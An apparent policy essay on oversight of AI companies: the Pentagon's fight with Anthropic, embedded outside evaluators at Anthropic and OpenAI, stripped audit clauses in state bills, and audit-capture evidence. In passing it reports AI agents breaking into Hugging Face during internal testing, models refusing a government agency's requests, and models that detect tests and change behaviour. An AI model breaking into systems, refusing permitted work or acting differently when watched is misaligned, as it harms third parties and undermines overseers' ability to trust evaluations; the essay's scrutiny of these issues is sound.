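Secrecy is harder to penetrate when the customer is the military. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, uses procurement data, other public records and interviews to trace the Pentagon's spending on AI. It found that contracts with companies specialising in AI had grown enormously since 2017, led by Palantir and Anduril. In 2025 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion for data and AI tools. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets, almost three times the system's original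 budget.

The military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, and intelligence bodies may classify their spending, so outsiders have only a partial view. Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check vendors' systems and monitor their performance, though they don't show how often vendors have refused. They report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide testing of major weapons systems and its work on assessing harm to civilians, while industry leaders have gained more influence over how it buys, tests and oversees AI.

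Buying an unproven system can be expensive even if nobody gets hurt. In 2018 Microsoft won an Army contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets that use AI. Toh and Ayoub report that Microsoft didn't produce an effective prototype, and the Army has since passed the contract to Anduril.

The Pentagon's right to inspect software depends largely on who paid for it. If taxpayers funded all of a custom program's development, the government can generally use, change and share the code freely. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower, and for ordinary commercial software the government usually accepts the vendor's standard licence. A company that develops a model with private money and then sells it to the military is therefore in a strong position to keep it closed.

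Procurement rules could change this by making access a condition of the sale. The records in the Pickett case are a useful starting point: test results, fault reports, change logs and, where necessary, the code. A contract could also let the agency choose outside evaluators, require new tests after each major update, and forbid the vendor from withholding error rates from courts, congressional auditors or people with the right clearance. Evaluators could work on the vendor's premises under confidentiality rules, with penalties for deliberate leaks but no automatic fine for a mistake.

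Vendors would reasonably object that this costs money and that small companies would find it hardest to comply. Agencies could limit the full requirements to systems that help decide whom to arrest, watch or attack. They should also settle the terms before signing, because an agency that has spent years building its work around a product can't easily threaten to leave.

The Pentagon imposes standard terms when it cares enough about them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". He could have required a right of inspection in the same way.

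### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand for that clause led to a public fight with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human control). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

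Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said a vendor could not have a veto over the military. A good democratic argument supports his position, since legislators and courts decide what the military may lawfully do and voters can remove the government, whereas Anthropic is unelected.

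The department also feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The America First Policy Institute supports the department, and its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) says that a vendor creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic had little actual control. Its two limits existed only in the contract. It had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

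On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Claude could hardly be both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

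Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. A California court ruled for the company on 27 August, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the laws define the risk differently, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

| | California court | Washington appeals court |
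|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld, two judges to one |

The courts also read the same facts differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. The appeals court cited refusals at one agency, apparently the same episode, as a reasonable basis to fear that Claude might fail in an operation. It also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, according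 to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations.

The California injunction still blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured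 the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

This dispute was about a vendor's limits on how a government could use its product, and neither side asked to audit the other. Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use Claude in two ways, but it didn't ask for inspectors to check. The department wanted the limits removed, but it would have learned nothing new from that about how Anthropic trains or tests its models.

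An audit could still have settled part of the dispute between the department and Anthropic. The department's original case rested largely on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, which the government later abandoned. An evaluator with access to the installed system could probably have checked that claim before the designation. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". Their size and opacity make independent testing more useful to a buyer that doesn't trust its supplier.

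Auditing the department would have mattered under either side's preferred contract. Someone would have had to check that the military kept to Anthropic's limits or, if the contract allowed all lawful uses, that its uses were lawful.

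## Why frontier AI companies invite evaluators but negotiate the terms

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, laptops, office space and access to its internal tools so that they could examine how it manages risk. No law required Anthropic to let them in. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public accountability as the reason, and ITPro quotes OpenAI as hoping that evaluators will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". But both companies have bargained hard over what evaluators may see and publish.

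### The companies' case for limits

Published findings can help attackers. Suppose an evaluator finds a phrasing that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Customers would like to know that the safeguards can fail, but anyone who reads the exact phrasing can use it until the company fixes the fault, and it may work on other companies' models too.

An evaluator's findings can also help rivals, for example because they might reveal which of many expensive training methods worked. Contractors claim trade secrets out of the same worry. Anthropic also cites safety, arguing that if rivals speed up, everyone has less time to prepare for more capable models.

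An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a period with access to its systems, data or staff, and may later work for a competitor. The company's secrets can therefore leak even if the evaluator publishes nothing. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about this. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but staff may say less in front of a colleague, and the ban could make evaluators harder to find because few people have the skills.

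Evaluators' methods are also immature. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced the company's first embedded evaluator, acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Even a well-established test can give a doubtful result. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it warned that the result depended heavily on how it handled some of the model's runs.

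A legislature that mandates immature tests may be stuck with them. Suppose a 2023 law had required every developer to give its models a particular biology exam. Within a few years the best models would have scored near the top, and the exam would no longer have separated dangerous models from merely knowledgeable ones, but companies would still have had to run it. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring an audit and letting an expert body update the tests, but it must then trust that body to keep them current.

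Finally, companies object to different rules in each state. *AI Audits*, a memo on proposed laws in Europe and four American states, explains that different definitions and reporting deadlines force companies to prepare the same evidence several times, while insurers set prices by the strictest state. If ten states each required a separate $4 million audit, a company would pay $40 million, but it would pay $6 million if all ten accepted one audit with a $200,000 supplement for each state. The memo proposes a similar arrangement, in which a single file based on the European Union's code of practice would also satisfy audit bills in Illinois and Michigan. States could therefore remove much of the cost by accepting one another's audits.

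Some of these objections apply to any audit, including the risk that an evaluator will leak secrets and the staff time required, but others are narrower. The danger that a published report will help attackers or rivals is a reason to restrict publication, but a company with only this concern could still show everything to an auditor who reports in confidence. Clashing state rules and outdated tests are problems with compulsory audits, so they can't explain why a company refuses a voluntary one. Immature methods are a good reason not to treat a favourable report as proof of safety, but a weak reason to keep evaluators out, since evaluators improve their methods mainly by using them.

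### What happened to the audit clauses in three American bills

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, originally relied on developers to certify their own compliance. The version that passed that August would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted report and let the state's attorney general see the unredacted version.

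Anthropic, one of several companies that wrote to politicians about the bill, offered its support in July if Wiener changed how the state would enforce it. It argued that safety practices were too new for a government agency to dictate, and preferred to hold companies liable when they caused serious harm. Wiener accepted many of its proposals and publicly credited the company. He dropped a planned new agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but he kept the audit clause. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

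OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws". Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September, mainly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The companies lobbied against a bill with an audit clause, but their best-known arguments were about other parts of it.

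Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to *AI Audits*, earlier drafts would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 and given auditors access to all materials they reasonably needed. An amendment on 2 September removed the audit requirement. The law that Newsom signed later that month requires companies to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

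In New York, an early draft of the RAISE Act required a yearly audit, a review of the company's internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The next version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had none of these. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating further changes, none of which restored the audit.

It's harder to say who was responsible, because a bill's amendments don't record who asked for them. *AI Audits* says the clauses were removed to help the bills pass, which is a reasonable inference, but the memo doesn't identify a company that requested the removals. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators removed the audit clause three weeks later, and Anthropic endorsed the bill six days after that.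 This sequence is consistent with a bargain, but also with legislators deciding for themselves that there were too few qualified auditors. The second explanation is less convincing in California, where the draft had allowed more than four years to train them.

In New York, the best-documented campaign came too late to explain why the RAISE Act lost its audit clause. In November 2025, months after the clause was removed, a political fund backed by OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would oppose the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

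The argument about uniform rules returned in 2026, when a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz calls the bill stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it was clearly better than nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics by listing decisions that he said had hurt the company, including its support for SB 53, and Mowshowitz accepts that they had. A company that objects only to inconsistent rules should be willing to accept a demanding national one, so the strength of the federal rules it proposes is better evidence of its motives than its complaints about the states.

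### Six days at OpenAI

Companies had let outsiders test their models for years before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates its support for independent tests before release to GPT-4, released in 2023. But companies usually controlled what the testers could publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company approved which of its private information METR could disclose.

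Evaluators could still publish criticism under such arrangements. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

OpenAI offered far more access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at the company. According to Reuters, they noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had done and told OpenAI, but didn't get a more complete set until their third visit. By then the investigation had grown to six days.

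The gaps aren't evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything. It had more than a thousand agents' records to assemble, and it eventually supplied more of them. But if the visit had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have had to draw conclusions from a less complete record. Evaluators therefore need enough time to discover what is missing and the right to come back for it.

OpenAI also commented on the draft report. The investigators said they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but they stood by their findings. They praised the access they eventually received. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

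Investigators understandably worry that a blunt report will make companies less likely to invite them in. Suppose it would lower the chance that a company invites investigators after a serious incident from 80% to 50%. Over ten incidents, there would be five outside investigations on average instead of eight. An investigator might reasonably soften one report to preserve the other three investigations. But if every investigator does this, readers of all eight reports will have to guess how much each one was toned down.

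The break-in also strengthened the case for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the agents were under test inside OpenAI when they attacked Hugging Face, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

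### From the September pledges to the October negotiations

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also host evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence", but it also wanted companies to agree the scope of the work beforehand and protect sensitive information.

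Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was to test models and safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic would be paying Accenture to evaluate it while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

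In private negotiations, the companies offered less than they had publicly pledged. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind already in use that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Another person said this causes arguments because the details a company regards as its most valuable property are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

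The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

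One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day.

### What Anthropic gave METR

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's six researchers have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, within those limits, employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic's announcement therefore doesn't limit METR to a list of approved interviewees.

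Anthropic also gave up the power to block METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. These terms come close to what Amodei had promised. They also suggest that Anthropic hadn't needed strict editorial control to protect its secrets, since it accepted a much narrower power ten days after reportedly asking for more.

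Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, but those in the middle tier get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons, and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic lists freedom to publish without prior restrictions among the conditions for evaluating frontier models, so by that standard SecureBio's position is inadequate for now. The company says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

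Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR's position depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

### What OpenAI gave its four evaluators

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each evaluator a specific task. The table sets out the terms as described by ITPro, Mother Jones and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through its training.

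| Evaluator and task | Access | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, with related training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI selects them, and Apollo may suggest names | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a separate test of its monitoring | Checkpoints and records from that run, within "agreed access" | General promise of discussions with the staff responsible | OpenAI's standard practice on redaction |
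| Transluce: gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's standard practice on redaction |
| Goodfire: what happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's own staff, with some public findings |

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. But it has agreed not to withhold data simply because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions, and Apollo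 can explain how any redacted evidence affects its conclusions.

The rule about interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it verifies the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model failed a safety test twice before it passed. Apollo can report this if the logs show all three runs, but it needs OpenAI's confirmation if nobody kept the logs. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because an employee may be mistaken or pass on gossip. But the rule is most restrictive when an employee's memory is the only evidence, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo meets. Apollo's main protection is that it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

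Staff already have reasons to be careful about what they tell outsiders. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who worked on controlling advanced AI, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him he was dismissed partly because of a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, but an employee who meets an evaluator will want to know exactly what the company allows them to say.

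METR has real independence in how it investigates, since it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but OpenAI selected the training run to be investigated. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. In its proposal, METR said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

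Goodfire's work looks least like an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug and improve models. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could make models safer without the public learning much about OpenAI.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee can usually ask a colleague an unplanned question or follow a problem into another project, but Apollo and Transluce need OpenAI's approval to do either. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, and Mowshowitz notes that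 the company didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may still go further.

OpenAI has loosened its terms for evaluators since June, when its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Its terms with Apollo rule out redactions made only to avoid embarrassment and let Apollo explain what it couldn't assess. Anthropic loosened its terms further, at least for METR. Both companies made these changes after the Hugging Face break-in and amid growing political pressure, so it is hard to know how long they would keep the new terms if there were less pressure and no recent incident.

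### METR's study of Anthropic's research

METR was already working at Anthropic when the company announced its new terms. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of AI. It had access to data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

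METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of test results gave a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered that number very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The result may overstate real progress, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

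METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't check this evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement about it, even though informed people could disagree.

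Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Other companies might then accelerate too, which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

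Competitors could use the evidence to build better AI more quickly, which is a good reason not to publish it but a much weaker reason to keep it from everyone else. A second group of experts, bound to secrecy and with no ties to a rival, could read the 100 pages and say whether they agreed with METR.

Anthropic may not have minded the main finding. It was awkward because the company's chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research had doubled in speed. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

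METR's second, less flattering finding was that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the overall acceleration of its research by AI. Anthropic wrote in that report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Describing that as "less than 2" is accurate, but "about 2" would have given many readers a different impression.

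In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold Anthropic used to decide when automated research might become dangerous.

Anthropic let METR publish both the criticism of its public report and the disagreement over the threshold, though it could have redacted the private figures as non-public information. This is decent evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its powers simply to avoid embarrassment. McCandlish also said the company had begun the project earlier in the year, well before Amodei's pledge, so the invitation can't have been only a response to the pressure that followed.

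### Companies that have offered less

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord. But the accord doesn't specify how independent evaluators should work, so a company can sign it without agreeing to let anyone read its internal records.

Google has allowed more limited tests. In 2024, outside groups had several weeks to test Gemini 1.5 Pro through a chat interface and an API, and they could turn off its safety filters. This let them look for dangerous abilities that the filters would otherwise hide, but they couldn't learn from these tests how Google had trained the model or decided to release it.

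xAI's record is mixed. It has given METR some access and free use of its models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In 2025 it signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. The chapter it signed is the one that deals with outside evaluation, so xAI accepted more scrutiny on paper than a company that rejected the whole code. Musk had also backed California's bill in 2024, when it still required yearly audits.

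Meta rejected the whole code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the underlying law. It has also put tens of millions of dollars into political funds that oppose strict state rules on AI. But for several years Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which let any researcher fine-tune them and examine their internals without asking permission. METR has likewise assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement.

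Open weights let evaluators publish whatever they find about a model without the company's approval. But even if OpenAI had published the weights of every model it released, the records that explained the attack on Hugging Face would have stayed inside the company.

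## Why critics say an audit run by the audited is no check

An incumbent has little need to refuse an audit if it can choose the auditor, pay for the work and decide what the public reads. An opinion article in Financial Express compares this to a drug company that funds a trial of its own medicine, picks the investigators, decides which findings they may publish, and then assures patients that the trial was independent. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can also set different terms for each evaluator, giving some much more time and access than others.

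If the critics are right, such an audit can be worse than none, because customers who have read a favourable report may be less careful with a system than if they knew nobody had checked it.

### How overseers come to serve the overseen

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Governments can do things that companies can't, such as fixing prices or forbidding newcomers to enter a market. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. Each company in the industry also has far more at stake than any one voter. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

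His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farms used many of them, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so had less to lose, since trucks competed with them mainly on short journeys. His theory fits less well with what happened in 1980, when Congress removed much of the regulation that protected trucking companies from competition, even though the companies and their main union objected.

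A private evaluator can offer a company credibility, although it can't keep the company's rivals out of the market. The company can offer fees, access or the prospect of more work in return, without either side openly acknowledging the exchange.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different failure in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't easily judge whether a university teaches well, so they checked whether it had a system for monitoring its teaching, and universities produced paperwork to show that they had one. Power thought staff might keep this paperwork separate from their real work, and the audit would change nothing, or they might distort their work to suit the audit. Either way, the audit was partly a ritual that comforted outsiders. After a scandal,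 people tended to blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing.

An AI company could easily pass an audit of this sort. Its policy might require a risk assessment before every release, and an auditor might check that staff had completed the forms but not whether an assessment had ever delayed a release. This can happen without corruption, so changing who pays the auditor might not prevent it.

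### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required each plant with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor and submit a yearly audit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

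Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the others in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
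- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if they had chosen numbers that would let the plants pass.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest firms.

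Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could close a plant for serious violations, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report.

Every plant in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fees or the repeat checks. A country that copied only the central pool for AI audits might get a much smaller effect.

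### Which parts would work for AI

| Part of the Gujarat system | What AI audits would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies that can't turn an evaluator away | Few evaluators have the skills |
| Central pool | Money from all the companies or from government | The company still controls access |
| Repeat checks | A second team with the same model version and records | Competent teams may honestly disagree |
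| Extra pay for accuracy | A correct answer to compare with | Often nobody knows it |

The largest difference is that pollution has an agreed measure. Two engineers who test the same chimney should get similar numbers, which can be compared with a legal limit. AI risk has no comparable measure or limit, and Ziosi and colleagues list the criteria for acceptable risk among the field's open problems. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, no measurement could settle the disagreement.

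Even the narrower measurements are unreliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Models may also notice that they are in a test and change their behaviour, whereas factory smoke does not change in response to being measured, although the owner can burn cleaner fuel on inspection day.

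Still, a second team could check many of the facts an AI auditor needs to establish, such as whether the company ran every test its policy required, whether it released the same version of the model that it tested, and how many monitoring alerts staff left unread. Two teams with the same logs should reach the same findings. Random assignment and repeat checks could therefore work reasonably well for audits of a company's conduct, even while experts disagree about how dangerous its models are.

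### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has already tried compulsory audits of algorithms, with employers in charge. A law that the city began enforcing in July 2023 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year and must post a summary online. The summary compares how often the software selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, for example, the ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

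Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the law's first months in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted the notices the law requires for applicants.

The investigators found reports from 18 of the 391 employers, but they couldn't tell whether the others had broken the law or weren't covered by it. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its own software does. The investigators couldn't see inside the companies to check how many used covered software. If 20 did, the compliance rate would be 90%, but if 200 did, it would be 9%.

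An employer might also save money by not publishing its ratio. Rejected applicants could use a published ratio in a discrimination case, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Enforcement has done little to resolve this. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, which had received only two complaints about such software in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed to have broken the law, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's complaint line, it misdirected about three-quarters of their calls. Relying on complaints was a poor strategy anyway, because applicants seldom know which software rejected them.

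The city could make silence informative by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses covered software and penalizing false answers. A similar rule could require AI companies to name the outside evaluators who asked to examine each new model and say which ones they turned away.

### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, the evaluators published conditions of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is a public letter from a group of research organisations. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. It sets five conditions:

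- **Independence.** Evaluators have full editorial control. The company doesn't own them, doesn't do other significant business with them and doesn't make any payment depend on their findings.
- **Variety.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and on specific grounds, such as security or privacy.
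- **Protection.** The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding survives them.
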